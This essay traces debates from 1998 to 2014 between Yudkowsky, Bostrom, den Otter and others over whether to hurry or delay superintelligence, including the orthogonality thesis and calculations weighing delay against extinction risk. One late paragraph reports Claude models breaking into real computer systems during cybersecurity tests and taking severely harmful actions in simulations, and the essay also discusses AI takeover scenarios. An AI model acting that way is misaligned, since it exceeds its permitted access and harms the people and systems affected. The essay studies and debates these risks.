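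Despite his doubts, Brown (1999) asked, "Where do I sign up?" when Yudkowsky proposed an open-source AI project as humanity's best hope. He wanted to make sure that the AI would still have a decent chance of being sane if a truck hit Yudkowsky halfway through the project. That same week, Brown listed the conditions that would make a sudden leap to superintelligence a serious possibility. One was that nobody wrote a program that could write software as well as a human until computers were much faster than the brain. By that reasoning, building AI early, on slower machines, would make a leap less likely.

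By March, Brown was arguing for speed because more people would die the longer immortality took. He saw little danger in going fast. He argued that if self-improvement was easy, the AI would soon have technology so exotic that it would have no use for human atoms, and if it was hard, many minds would advance together. The first argument is weak, because such an AI might still kill people as a side effect of something else. But Brown's position shows that someone could reject Yudkowsky's claim that there was an emergency and still want to hurry, provided they thought AI was safe.

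### Bostrom's case for precautions

Nick Bostrom accepted "sooner is better" as a rule of thumb, but thought it had exceptions. In the December 1998 exchange he advised taking as many precautions as there was time for. Yudkowsky replied that delay always did harm, though how much depended on circumstances. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop.

Bostrom (1998) answered that people should get involved in developing superintelligence early, before the work gained momentum, and take control of its direction. He proposed giving the superintelligence a strong desire to follow a moral system that valued human survival. In case that system contained mistakes, he suggested a clause allowing humans or their descendants to overrule its other laws by democratic decision.

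Yudkowsky thought built-in values were more dangerous than none. A machine with an overly rigid definition of "human" might keep people alive forever while forbidding them to upload or even relieve their boredom. He wanted the AI to look for correct answers instead. The difficulty is real, since a small error in a superintelligence's goal could have terrible results. But this is a reason to spend longer on the goal before starting the machine, as Bostrom advised.

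Bostrom also had a reply for anyone unsure whether human survival mattered, which he called a "moral insurance policy". He argued that the universe has plenty of resources, so keeping humans would take few of them, while destroying humans would be an enormous mistake if human life turned out to have great moral value. This is a strong answer to Yudkowsky, whose main reason for wanting a superintelligence was that nobody yet knew what was valuable. Yudkowsky had also said that it would be immoral to make sure the machines were kind to humans. Bostrom replied that even if it were slightly immoral, people should do it because they wanted to survive.

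### Uploading everyone at once

On 22 July 1999 den Otter called it "reckless to the point of being suicidal" to create a superintelligence and hope it would be kind. He wanted to concentrate on uploading and then upload everyone in the project at the same moment, so nobody got a head start. In March he had imagined a small group, bound by contract, that would become superintelligent together.

Hughes (1999), in *IA vs. AI was*, agreed about the danger. He had long promoted intelligence amplification in place of AI, and he complained that many AI researchers did not have people's best interests in mind. Brown thought uploading was much harder than its supporters realised and recommended starting with links between brains and computers, so that people would move into software gradually. Den Otter accepted this and said he had used "uploading" to mean the whole range of such technologies. Because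 uploading was probably harder than AI, he wanted to put extra effort into it and strongly discourage attempts to build conscious machines.

Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost the same words as den Otter to describe attempts to slow the Singularity. By his own dates, ordinary people could not upload until 2060, so den Otter would have to prevent nanotechnological war for 45 years, rival AI for 40 and early uploading by anyone else for 20.

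Den Otter corrected the first two figures. His group needed only the first working uploads, which Yudkowsky expected in 2040, so the waits were 25 and 20 years. He also argued that people could hide from nanotechnology, flee from it into space or even fight it, but could not do any of these against a superhuman AI. The correction was right, but den Otter still had no method for stopping every government and laboratory for twenty years. He joked that stopping Yudkowsky would not be hard. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can steer a car by shooting out its tyres, and that shooting him would gain only a few years.

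Yudkowsky also argued that den Otter's odds were ten times better with AI than with uploading. He put den Otter's chance of being among the first six people to upload at one in a billion if luck alone decided, and at 1 per cent at the very best. He put the chance that AI would be benevolent at 10 per cent at worst. Den Otter asked why there should be only six places. With 600 or 6,000 places, and so few people interested, he thought the participants might have up to a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and everyone else more than 10 per cent.

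Yudkowsky's comparison is misleading because his 1 per cent was one man's chance of a place, while his 10 per cent was the chance of a good result for everyone once AI arrived. His own AI might also arrive too late. In August he put his chance of success between 30 and 40 per cent. If he meant the chance of finishing before nanotechnology, and the figure was 30 per cent, multiplying it by his pessimistic 10 per cent gives a 3 per cent chance of a kind AI arriving in time.

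Hughes accepted the figures for uploading but asked why an AI was likely to be benevolent. Hughes also suggested developing nanotechnology as an open-source project, so that secretive governments and companies would not have sole control of it. Two days later, Yudkowsky repeated his fifty-fifty estimate to den Otter, explaining that the evidence conflicted. This honestly admitted ignorance but did not give the reason to expect benevolence that Hughes had asked for.

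Den Otter made his best objection on 5 August. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to transform engineering within a year of the first molecular assembler, so den Otter asked why uploading should take another 25 years. The article Yudkowsky had cited for the 2040 date did not take nanotechnology into account, and den Otter could not find the date in it.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, conceded both points the same day. He replaced the old date with a timetable that started when nanotechnology arrived:

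| Time after nanotechnology arrives | What Yudkowsky expected |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Self-copying weapons |
| 6 months | Spaceships |
| 1 year | Defences against accidental grey goo |
| 2 years | A working colony on the Moon |
| 4 years | Uploading |

Yudkowsky then expected nanotechnology in 2015 and AI in 2020. If nanotechnology arrived on that date, uploading would follow in 2019, a year before AI. Four days earlier, he had written that he would be "a big uploading fan" if uploading came before AI. He still preferred AI because he believed that nanotechnological weapons would arrive almost four years before uploading and that nothing would ever stop them. But an AI finished in 2020 would also arrive after the weapons. His preference therefore depended entirely on speeding up AI by more than five years, which would have been impossible if AI were slowed down, as den Otter wanted.

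### Trusting people or machines

Den Otter expected any superintelligence to seek total control, because a rival could threaten its resources. More answered that total control was not desirable "even if it were me who had that total control". He argued that den Otter's reasoning implied adults should keep children ignorant so that the children would not grow up to compete with them. He also thought that a richer and better educated Africa would benefit everyone, and that superintelligences would similarly gain by trading with uploaded humans.

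Den Otter replied that beyond a certain level of power, the losses from competition outweigh the gains. A superintelligence could build more computing power whenever it met an obstacle, so it would not need partners. Yudkowsky agreed. More was right that the strong can profit from trading with the weak, but trade protects the weak only while buying what they have is cheaper than taking it. He thought no mind would ever be powerful enough to ignore everyone else, but he still wanted humans to face possible enemies from a position of strength. He also favoured intelligence amplification for a personal reason: "I want to *become* something better."

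Yudkowsky did not think upgrading people would make them trustworthy. He had told Brown that he might trust himself or two others he named, but that he would "trust an AI over any of us". In March 1999 he explained that he would not trust any mind unless he could see its source code, and that he would trust the AI he was designing more than himself. He thought an upgraded person was much more likely than an AI to go insane, because evolution had not prepared the human brain for redesign.

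Den Otter replied that a fallible human would write the first version of the AI, that a bug in it could grow as the AI rewrote itself, and that the armed forces would probably have a working AI first. Yudkowsky had a good case against giving one enhanced person unlimited power, but seeing an AI's code helps only if the reader can predict the AI's behavior from it. That is especially hard for a program designed to replace its own code, and in 1999 Yudkowsky had no working seed AI to inspect.

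He admitted in August that he might not worry enough about people misusing AI. He hoped an AI would jump so quickly from below human intelligence to far above it that nobody could use it as a weapon on the way. If Hanson was right that growth would be gradual, the plan could be less safe as well as slower, because there might be years in which an AI was clever enough to be a terrible weapon and still obeyed whoever owned it.

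### Joy's call to give up the technologies

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a much larger audience with an article in *Wired* magazine. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Joy had become anxious in 1998, after meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He feared these technologies more than nuclear weapons because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories.

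Joy saw relinquishment as the only realistic answer, meaning that people would stop developing technologies that were too dangerous and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He took hope from the American decision to give up biological weapons and the treaties that followed. He thought verifying compliance would be difficult but possible.

Kurzweil replied that a broad ban would sacrifice great medical benefits and drive the work underground, where less responsible people would continue it. He supported narrower limits, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. John Seely Brown of Xerox and the historian Paul Duguid objected that Joy had treated technology as if society had no influence on it. They pointed to genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable until public opposition slowed it.

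The history of biological weapons gives some support to Kurzweil, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty that banned them and then secretly ran a huge programme. But genetically modified food counts against Vinge's claim that nobody can hold back a profitable technology, and so against the argument that someone will build superintelligence anyway. How well a ban works depends partly on what the forbidden work requires, since a government can find a large factory more easily than it can find a few people with ordinary laboratory equipment.

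### What became of grey goo

Some people who worked on nanotechnology thought Joy was alarmed about the wrong thing. *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a reply from those circles, describes months of depression about grey goo, and then the discovery that it was harder to design than people had first thought. The mathematician John von Neumann had described a self-copying machine half a century earlier, and nobody had built one.

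In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that grey goo, or self-copying machines that consume the living world, would give off a great deal of heat. If the machines spread quickly, people could detect the heat, and if they spread slowly enough to hide it, people would have more time to respond. Eric Drexler, who had made grey goo famous in 1986, went further in a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix. They concluded that factories using molecular machines would not need any that copied themselves and lived off the environment, that such machines would be very difficult to build, and that there would be little reason to build them. They considered other nanotechnological weapons a more serious danger.

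These conclusions support Brown's view that nobody would produce grey goo easily or by accident. They are less damaging to Yudkowsky's argument, because he mainly feared deliberate weapons. But they do not support his belief that such weapons would arrive within about fifteen years, and his case for haste depended on that date.

### Answered and unanswered objections

Yudkowsky answered den Otter's proposal in detail and showed how hard it would be to carry out. He also gave real arguments against trusting an enhanced human. He said much less in reply to Brown about the difficulty of designing nanotechnology, or to Hanson about why improvements would not become harder to find.

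He largely ignored the question of consent. He told den Otter to go ahead with uploading as long as he did not slow anyone else down, and said that he himself did nothing to hinder nanotechnology, although he expected it to destroy the world. This was less fair than it sounded, because a hostile AI would kill den Otter whether or not he had agreed to the experiment. Den Otter's plan had a similar fault, since it would have left everyone outside his group dependent on the goodwill of those inside it.

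Den Otter asked what Yudkowsky hoped to achieve that was worth killing everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky again answered that he wanted someone to find out what was right, but he did not explain why other people should risk their lives for the answer.

Yudkowsky did not reconcile his dismissal of the benefits of delay with his concern about daily deaths. When den Otter said that ten more years of life would be worth having even if AI killed everyone afterwards, Yudkowsky calculated that humanity had already lived about five trillion years in total. He considered ten more years for each of six billion people insignificant because they would add only about 1 per cent. Den Otter replied that ten years matter to the person who lives them. The argument for hurrying because 150,000 people die each day also assumes that the lives of people now alive matter, however many others have lived before them.

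## How the first advocate of speed changed his mind, 2000 to 2008

Yudkowsky gave up his plan in stages between 2000 and 2002, after he began working on how to give an AI a morality. The objections on the Extropian list had not persuaded him to do so. He explained the change in September 2008, in a series of essays on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

He wrote the essays largely from memory. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he said he couldn't stand reading his old work and wasn't sure of the order, or even the year, of some events. His messages from the 1990s confirm most of what he says he used to believe, but there is less evidence to check his account of how he stopped believing it.

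### The argument he gave up

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky traces his mistake to arguments with his parents. When he questioned their religion, they told him that experience and wisdom mattered more than intelligence. He decided that anyone who played down intelligence did not understand it. Years later, someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral. He thought the questioner was also underrating intelligence, because Yudkowsky had worked out his own ethics by reasoning, and because nobody could explain to a chimpanzee why two selfish players both lose by refusing to cooperate.

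The argument behind his indifference to method, put together from the essays and the earlier messages, runs as follows.

1. Some things are worth doing, whether or not anyone yet knows what they are.
2. A mind that is intelligent enough will find out what they are.
3. Any mind that finds out what it should do will do it.
4. A superintelligence is intelligent enough.
5. Any superintelligence will therefore do what is right, whoever builds it and however they build it.

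The third premise is false. Yudkowsky wrote in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that he had not thought to state it. He had imagined "should" as a force that moves any mind able to perceive it, and had assumed that this force was what people mean by "right".

These are two different meanings of "should." If it means whatever would move every possible mind, there may be no such thing, and if there is, it need not have anything to do with kindness or justice. If it means what people ordinarily mean by it, a mind can know exactly what is right and not want to do it. The premise seems obvious only to someone who uses the first meaning to explain why the machine will act and the second to explain why people will like the result.

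His old reply to people who feared that a superintelligence would kill everyone has the same gap. As he reconstructs it, he told them they must believe either that killing everyone was right, though they could give no reason why, or that nothing was right, which left them no grounds to object. His reply left out the possibility they feared, that a superintelligence would kill everyone even though it was wrong.

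Yudkowsky blamed part of the failure on his argument that the possibility that nothing matters cancels out. Because he believed he had shown that he could ignore that possibility, he saw no need to define "intelligence" or "meaning" precisely. He was good at finding flaws in other people's arguments, and thought he would have found the flaw in his own position if he had treated it as harshly.

### Benevolence becomes something to design

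Yudkowsky still thought he was right when he began to study AI morality in 2000. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalls treating this work as a backup in case life turned out to have no meaning. Having a backup made it easier to admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been mistaken, and later a 20 per cent chance, because a mistake no longer had to mean the end of the world.

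In the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that makes real plans and whose actions benefit humans without harming them. He ruled out any design that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a design would fail once the AI improved. He also thought cautious designers should assume they could not restrain an AI by force.

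He explained what the designers should aim for by imagining a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions ultimately want fewer accidents. An AI controlling the traffic could share that aim and find out which side is safer, so its programmers would not have to settle the question. An ideal Friendly AI would also act well even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that required.

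This kept part of his old hope, that a machine could improve on its makers' philosophy, but the makers now had to build that ability into it. His old confidence still shows in places, such as his discussion of an AI that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and kills everyone by turning the whole solar system into computers to do it. He argued that people see at once that this is unfriendly because they have a complicated sense of judgement, and that an AI which fully understood that judgement might need no compromises in its design. But an AI could understand human judgement perfectly without using it to choose its actions. Much of the rest of the document is about how to build goals that would make an AI act on that judgement.

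His practical strategy changed much less than his theory. He dropped his 1999 idea of a huge open-source project, but he still argued against regulating AI or giving it up, and he still wanted the Singularity Institute to start programming as soon as it had the money. He later thought he should have stopped and reconsidered everything, because he had just abandoned the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous. Because he changed his mind a little at a time, he could revise his argument for the same strategy after each change.

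The institute that published the document later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and became known for warning against superintelligence. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, its founder, Yudkowsky, describes the thinking it grew from. He says his aim from 1996 to 2000 was to get "a superintelligence, any superintelligence, as fast as possible", preferably by trying every promising method at once.

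### A mind that steers toward whatever goal it has

In 2002, while Yudkowsky was writing about how evolution had produced human intelligence, a reader named Emil Gilliam asked him whether his proposed AI was too much like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind would probably be too hard to build, because the engineers would not understand it.

He changed his view while trying to write a science-fiction story. The story involved a physical effect that constrained earlier events so that they led to a particular outcome. The effect had no thoughts or wishes, but it reliably produced that outcome. He compared it with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three push the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

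A simple artificial mind of this type works in four steps:

1. It takes in information about the world.
2. It predicts what would happen after each action it could take.
3. It scores the predicted outcomes.
4. It takes the action with the best score.

Learning improves the predictions in the second step, but nothing in the process shifts the scoring in the third step towards kinder outcomes. A builder could write a scoring rule that favours almost anything.

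Suppose a machine scores outcomes by the number of paperclips they contain. A weak version can only think of running a factory, which would make a million. A more intelligent version also thinks of seizing the world's metal, which would make a trillion and leave everyone dead. It may know more moral philosophy than any human, but it will use it only to predict who will resist. The weak version was harmless because it could not think of the second plan, so here greater intelligence makes the machine's behaviour worse.

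Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Under the thesis, even if moral truths exist and a superintelligence discovers them, the discovery need not change what the superintelligence is trying to do.

Yudkowsky now concluded that his own 1997 design, as far as it was coherent enough to do anything, would definitely have wiped out humanity for no purpose. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. The likely reason is that a machine still searching for its goal will collect resources that would help with any goal, and will have no reason to leave any for people.

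In a comment on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Roko objected that not every mind works by scoring outcomes, and said he had seen no evidence that minds which rewrite themselves come to work this way. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not fit the description well. The objection matters for predicting what a particular AI will do, but the old argument that *any* superintelligence would be good still fails, because one possible design that is both highly intelligent and indifferent to people is enough to refute it. A builder who does not care about method has no way to avoid such a design.

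### "I'm not ready"

By late 2002, Yudkowsky had decided he did not know how to build a safe AI and had to stop trying until he did. He recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that this was hard to say among people who wanted to create AGI, because they respected those who were writing code or were ready to start once funded. He also thought he had never believed, at a gut level, that the project could fail. He had always worn a seat belt because he knew he could die, but he had thought of the future as indestructible.

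In March 1999 he had given humanity about a 3 per cent chance without an early AI. He now thought the 1997 design was certain to kill everyone, so rushing to build it was worse than waiting, even by that pessimistic estimate. This did not prove that every quick project would fail, but it did show how unreliable his confidence had been, since he had spent about six years planning around ideas like these without noticing what they would do.

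Yudkowsky drew a stricter lesson. He compared building an AI to stepping on ground that might hide a landmine, and wrote that only one rule could have saved him: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He argued that people who do not understand a danger cannot work out how much their ignorance might harm them, so they should not use it as a reason to take the risk. His rule is too strong as a general rule because it assumes that standing still is safe, and someone under fire may be right to run across a minefield.

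Yudkowsky still thought that time mattered, although he was now racing against other AI builders instead of nanotechnology. In a December 2004 mailing-list message, he wrote that someone had to build a Friendly AI before anyone put together a careless one that improved itself, and that the careless one would be easier to build. But he no longer believed that winning the race would be enough. "Being the best counts for absolutely nothing; you have to be adequate", he wrote. If a rival's AI is certain to kill everyone and yours has a 99 per cent chance of doing so, beating the rival raises humanity's chance of survival by only one percentage point.

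The AI researcher Shane Legg objected under the 2008 essay that a project which solved safety first would probably not finish first.

Yudkowsky had also become more willing to consider other routes. In 1999 he had rejected intelligence amplification as too slow. A comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quotes his message of 9 December 2002, in which he said he would like to see organisations working on it and offered his ideas to anyone who would spend at least $100 million a year. He doubted this would happen, because people were not paying enough attention and computers kept getting faster.

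### An old plan with a new reason

In his essays, Yudkowsky explains how he came to want superintelligence built before nanotechnology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he describes growing up with the belief that scientists and engineers had improved life while frightened people tried to stop them. One of his main influences was a book he read at nine, in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle argued against predictions of famine and exhausted resources.

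He still thought this belief had some basis. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful medicines, but causes between 20,000 and 120,000 by delaying good ones. On those figures, caution causes at least four times as many casualties as it prevents. However, doctors can withdraw a bad drug and learn from the mistake, which would be impossible if an AI killed everyone.

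In 1997 or 1998, he heard other enthusiasts say that defending against nanotechnology would be easy. Some imagined impregnable walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had had the advantage since 1945. During this argument he noticed for the first time that humanity might not survive. He suspected that he had missed the danger because he was too attached to the benefits he expected from the technology.

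He then decided that the world needed AI as quickly as possible, so that it would come before nanotechnology. He said in 2008 that he had already been planning to do this, "but now, with a different reason." His old messages support this, since he was calling for speed two years before he told Brown that he wanted to beat the nanotechnologists.

When someone keeps a plan after abandoning the original reasons for it, those reasons were probably not why they kept to it. The new reason could still be true. If nanotechnological weapons really had been about to destroy the world, Yudkowsky would have been right to hurry, however he came to think so. But other people should give little weight to the mere fact that he had found an argument for hurrying.

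When an enthusiast finds a convincing argument for speed, that may be only weak evidence that speed is the best policy. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that it is, and the enthusiast would find such an argument 95 per cent of the time if speed were best and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. Hearing that the enthusiast has found one should raise your estimate only to about 51 per cent. If the enthusiast would find one only 20 per cent of the time when speed was not best, your estimate should rise to about 83 per cent. In either case, you would learn more by examining the argument itself and asking what evidence would have made its author slow down.

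The same suspicion could apply to Yudkowsky's later views. A reader hinted at this by asking how much Yudkowsky's past failures had lowered his confidence in what he now thought. But in 2002 he changed his plan as well as his reasons. He stopped preparing to write the AI and, as a result, lost standing among the people he wanted to impress.

### Does better reasoning lead to better values?

In the 2004 message, Yudkowsky still held that intelligence has something to do with morality in humans, and said his mistake had been to assume the same of AI. People often behave better when they learn more. Someone who discovers that an animal feels pain may stop hurting it, and someone who thinks carefully about a prejudice may see that it has no basis.

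The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has recently defended the idea that this might also be true of machines. He argues that anyone who believes intelligence and goals are independent in practice cannot regard education as a way of making people better. He points out that most of Germany's greatest scientists, including Max Planck, despised Nazism. He also argues that a paperclip-making AI clever enough to deceive everyone would have to understand moral philosophy better than any human. He accepts that it might never use this understanding to question its own goal, but denies that this is obvious.

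Some philosophers who believe in objective moral truths go further. They argue that a superintelligence would need to discover truths of mathematics and logic, which nobody can see or touch, and should be able to discover moral truths by the same kind of reasoning. They often cite Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. It seems that a fully rational person would see that this preference is absurd and drop it.

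Parfit's example can also support the other side. The man makes no factual mistake, since he knows the pain will be just as bad on Tuesday and that he will be the one who feels it. He can be consistent and still want something absurd. The disagreement is therefore about whether "rational" means good at reasoning or also includes wanting the right things. If it includes both, a rational superintelligence will be good by definition, but its builders cannot assume that making a machine more intelligent will make it rational in that sense.

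Aaronson's point about education has a similar limit. Education can improve people who already care somewhat about others by showing them whom their actions affect. Modern AI systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they may acquire some of the same concern. This makes his argument stronger for them than it would have been for the designs of the 1990s. But their values would then depend on what they learned from and how people trained them, so the method would matter a great deal. Even someone who gave any superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of turning out good would have reason to spend time on the 50 per cent chance that it would not.

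In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error connected the tests to the internet. In a simulation based on the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 21 per cent for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the models. Behaviour therefore neither improved nor worsened steadily with ability. Mythos 5 was able to recognise the danger. Separate copies of it, each shown a single piece of evidence from the real incident, judged 79 per cent of the evidence to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions. A version of Mythos 5 that received extra alignment training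 from midway through the training process showed less biased reasoning, scoring 2.8 on a scale where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The simulation gives only a rough idea of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, because the testers were trying to provoke it, and whenever a model did severe harm it had said, correctly, that the situation was at least partly fake. Tests of these models cannot settle what a mind far beyond any human would value, but they do not support the expectation that good behaviour will come from ability alone.

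## What delay costs and which technology should come first, 2002 to 2014

While Yudkowsky was giving up his plan, Nick Bostrom was developing a more careful argument for reaching superintelligence early. On the Extropian list he had accepted "sooner is better" as a rule of thumb. Between 2002 and 2014 he worked out what the rule depends on, and his advice moved from haste towards delay.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

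Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, listed the ways humanity might suddenly die out, roughly in order of how probable he thought they were. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that people live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent.

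Like Kurzweil, Bostrom doubted that governments could enforce a complete ban on a profitable technology, but he thought people could influence which technologies came first. He proposed "differential technological development," which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order. Under this approach, governments would, for example, promote vaccine research and delay the development of biological weapons.

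He counted superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, and he completed his reasoning a year later in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003).

1. If superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to face its dangers anyway.
2. A superintelligence that turned out well could protect people from nanotechnological weapons.
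3. Nanotechnology would do little to protect people from a superintelligence.
4. If superintelligence comes first, humanity faces one danger and then has help with the other. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both.
5. The total risk is therefore lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

This argument is a scholarly version of Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology, and it holds even if superintelligence is the greater danger. Suppose nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity, superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance, and a good superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. Humanity then has a 70 per cent chance of survival if superintelligence comes first, but only 56 per cent (0.80 × 0.70) if nanotechnology does.

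If the extra years brought the risk from superintelligence below 12.5 per cent, humanity would instead do better to face nanotechnology first. Care and speed can therefore conflict, and Bostrom did not explain in 2003 how much of one to give up for the other.

The argument is also about the order in which the technologies arrive, which makes it a weaker reason to hurry than it seems. If nanotechnology is fifty years away, a superintelligence finished in forty years would still come first, as would one finished in ten. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop advanced nanotechnology quickly, and he saw this as an advantage because it would shorten the time between the first dangerous self-copying machines and a defence against them. But this helps only if the superintelligence, or whoever controls it, aims to build the defence.

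### The price of a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. He based his estimate on the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own.

1. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
2. Computers built around one star might perform 10^42 operations a second.
3. A human brain performs about 10^17 operations a second, so each star could support 10^25 simulated minds at once, and all the stars together 10^38.
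4. If a life lasts a century, a century of delay costs 10^38 potential lives.
5. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so each second of delay costs roughly 10^29 potential lives.

His lower estimate counts only biological humans, for readers who doubt that a computer could contain a person. Ten billion humans around each star would make 10^23 people, so each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

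Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though these figures seem to favour speed overwhelmingly, because a delay loses only the beginning of the future and extinction loses all of it. If the future would last T years, a delay of D years loses D/T of its value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point raises the expected value of the future by at least 1 per cent, so a delay that achieves this cut is worth accepting as long as D is less than 0.01 × T. Galaxies last for billions of years, and even if T is only one billion, the limit on D is 10 million years. Bostrom therefore wrote that a one-point cut in existential risk would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

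The number of lives cancels out of this comparison, so it doesn't matter whether each second of delay loses ten trillion lives or 10^29. The result depends on how long humanity can expect to last. If people still faced a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year after building superintelligence, they could expect to survive for only about a century, and a one-point cut in the risk would justify about one year of delay. Bostrom's answer therefore depends on the assumption that a civilisation which survives the coming dangers will be extremely safe afterwards.

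In Bostrom's paper, "astronomical waste" means the loss from delay, which he thought was enormous but much less important than the loss from extinction. Later writers usually apply the phrase to extinction instead, according to the *Astronomical waste* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively.

### Whose future counts

The calculation assumes the impersonal view, on which good lives count equally whether or not the people who would live them exist yet. On the person-affecting view, only what happens to people who exist, or will exist anyway, counts, so extinction is bad because of what it does to the people it kills. Bostrom estimated that the six billion people then alive would lose an average of about 40 years of life each. If none of them could live to see humanity settle space, preventing extinction would be very important, but on a similar scale to fighting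 poverty and disease.

However, he thought nobody could be sure of that. A superintelligence or a medical breakthrough might stop ageing within a few decades, and he considered it unjustified to put the chance below about 1 per cent. Those who benefited might live for billions of years. People alive today could miss that by dying in a catastrophe or of old age first, so someone who takes the person-affecting view has to weigh safety against speed. In a note to his 2002 paper, Bostrom allowed that if much of the future's value lay in today's people being there to enjoy it, the 150,000 deaths a day that troubled Yudkowsky were part of an existential disaster already under way.

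If only people then alive count, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about as many lives as ordinary deaths took in a year, so it would justify a delay of about one year. On the impersonal view, which also counts people who could live in the future, the same cut would justify a delay of ten million years. Two people who agree about every risk can therefore disagree by a factor of ten million about how long to wait.

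In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the person-affecting view favours rushing, because almost everyone now alive will otherwise be dead within a century. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion post for an online reading group on the book, adds that people should become cautious again once they have a reasonable chance of living much longer by other means, because they then have much more to lose in a catastrophe.

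The people alive today also have different interests. An eighty-year-old may need superintelligence within ten years, while a twenty-year-old can wait for a safer version. A builder who cared only about living people would still favor some over others, and the person-affecting view does not give the builder the right to make that choice.

### Dangers of waiting and dangers of the change itself

In the book, Bostrom withdrew much of his earlier support for speed. He pointed out that arguments for building superintelligence sooner assume it will be equally dangerous whenever it arrives, but he expected the danger to fall considerably over several decades. Researchers had only recently recognised the problem of controlling a superintelligence, and had found most of their best ideas in roughly the previous ten years. With more time, they might find better ones, and countries might learn to cooperate.

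Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. A state risk comes from remaining in a particular situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth in the next century than in the next decade. A step risk comes from making a change and depends mainly on how well prepared people are when they make it. Bostrom thought the creation of superintelligence might be a step risk if it happened suddenly, in which case it would matter little whether the final leap took milliseconds or hours.

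State risks are a reason to hurry if the next situation is safer, while step risks are a reason to prepare. Bostrom judged that the state risks of his time were low enough that a ten-year delay would add very little danger, and that ten years of preparation might help a great deal.

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* suggests that most existential risk comes from steps, because human activity causes most of it and natural dangers are usually state risks. But human-caused risks can be state risks too. The danger of nuclear war, for example, accumulates with every year that countries keep their weapons. AI may also become partly a state risk if it improves gradually, because each new system would be a step and people would face further risk every year they depended on systems they could not fully control.

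*Superintelligence 27* reports Kenzi Amodei's view that Bostrom might have underestimated the dangers of waiting. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have found no sign of another civilisation, so something must make it extremely rare for a star to produce a civilisation that spreads across space. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it probably isn't an AI that takes over and spreads, because such an AI would be as visible as a civilisation that spread. In that case, some other danger might be stopping civilisations before they develop AI.

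Readers of the post replied that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving its planet, and that the known dangers do not look deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation. The obstacle may instead be in our past, because life may almost never begin. The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is a reason to be somewhat uncertain about the dangers of waiting, but it is not enough to estimate them.

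### Finding the best year

An example shows how to balance the two kinds of danger. Suppose that every year without superintelligence carries a 0.5 per cent risk of an existential catastrophe, which a good superintelligence would end. Building it today carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If people wait n years, the chance of a good outcome is

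0.995^n × (1 − 0.20 × 0.9^n)

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the superintelligence then turns out well.

| Years of waiting | Survive the wait | Superintelligence turns out well | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 88.2% | 86.0% |
| 14 | 93.2% | 95.4% | 89.0% |
| 30 | 86.0% | 99.2% | 85.3% |
| 50 | 77.8% | 99.9% | 77.8% |

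The best time to go ahead is after 14 years, when the transition risk is 4.6 per cent. Another year of research would lower that risk by 0.46 percentage points, but another year of waiting would reduce the 95.4 per cent chance of success by 0.5 per cent of its value, or 0.48 points, which is slightly more. Any date between year 10 and year 20 gives a result within one point of the best.

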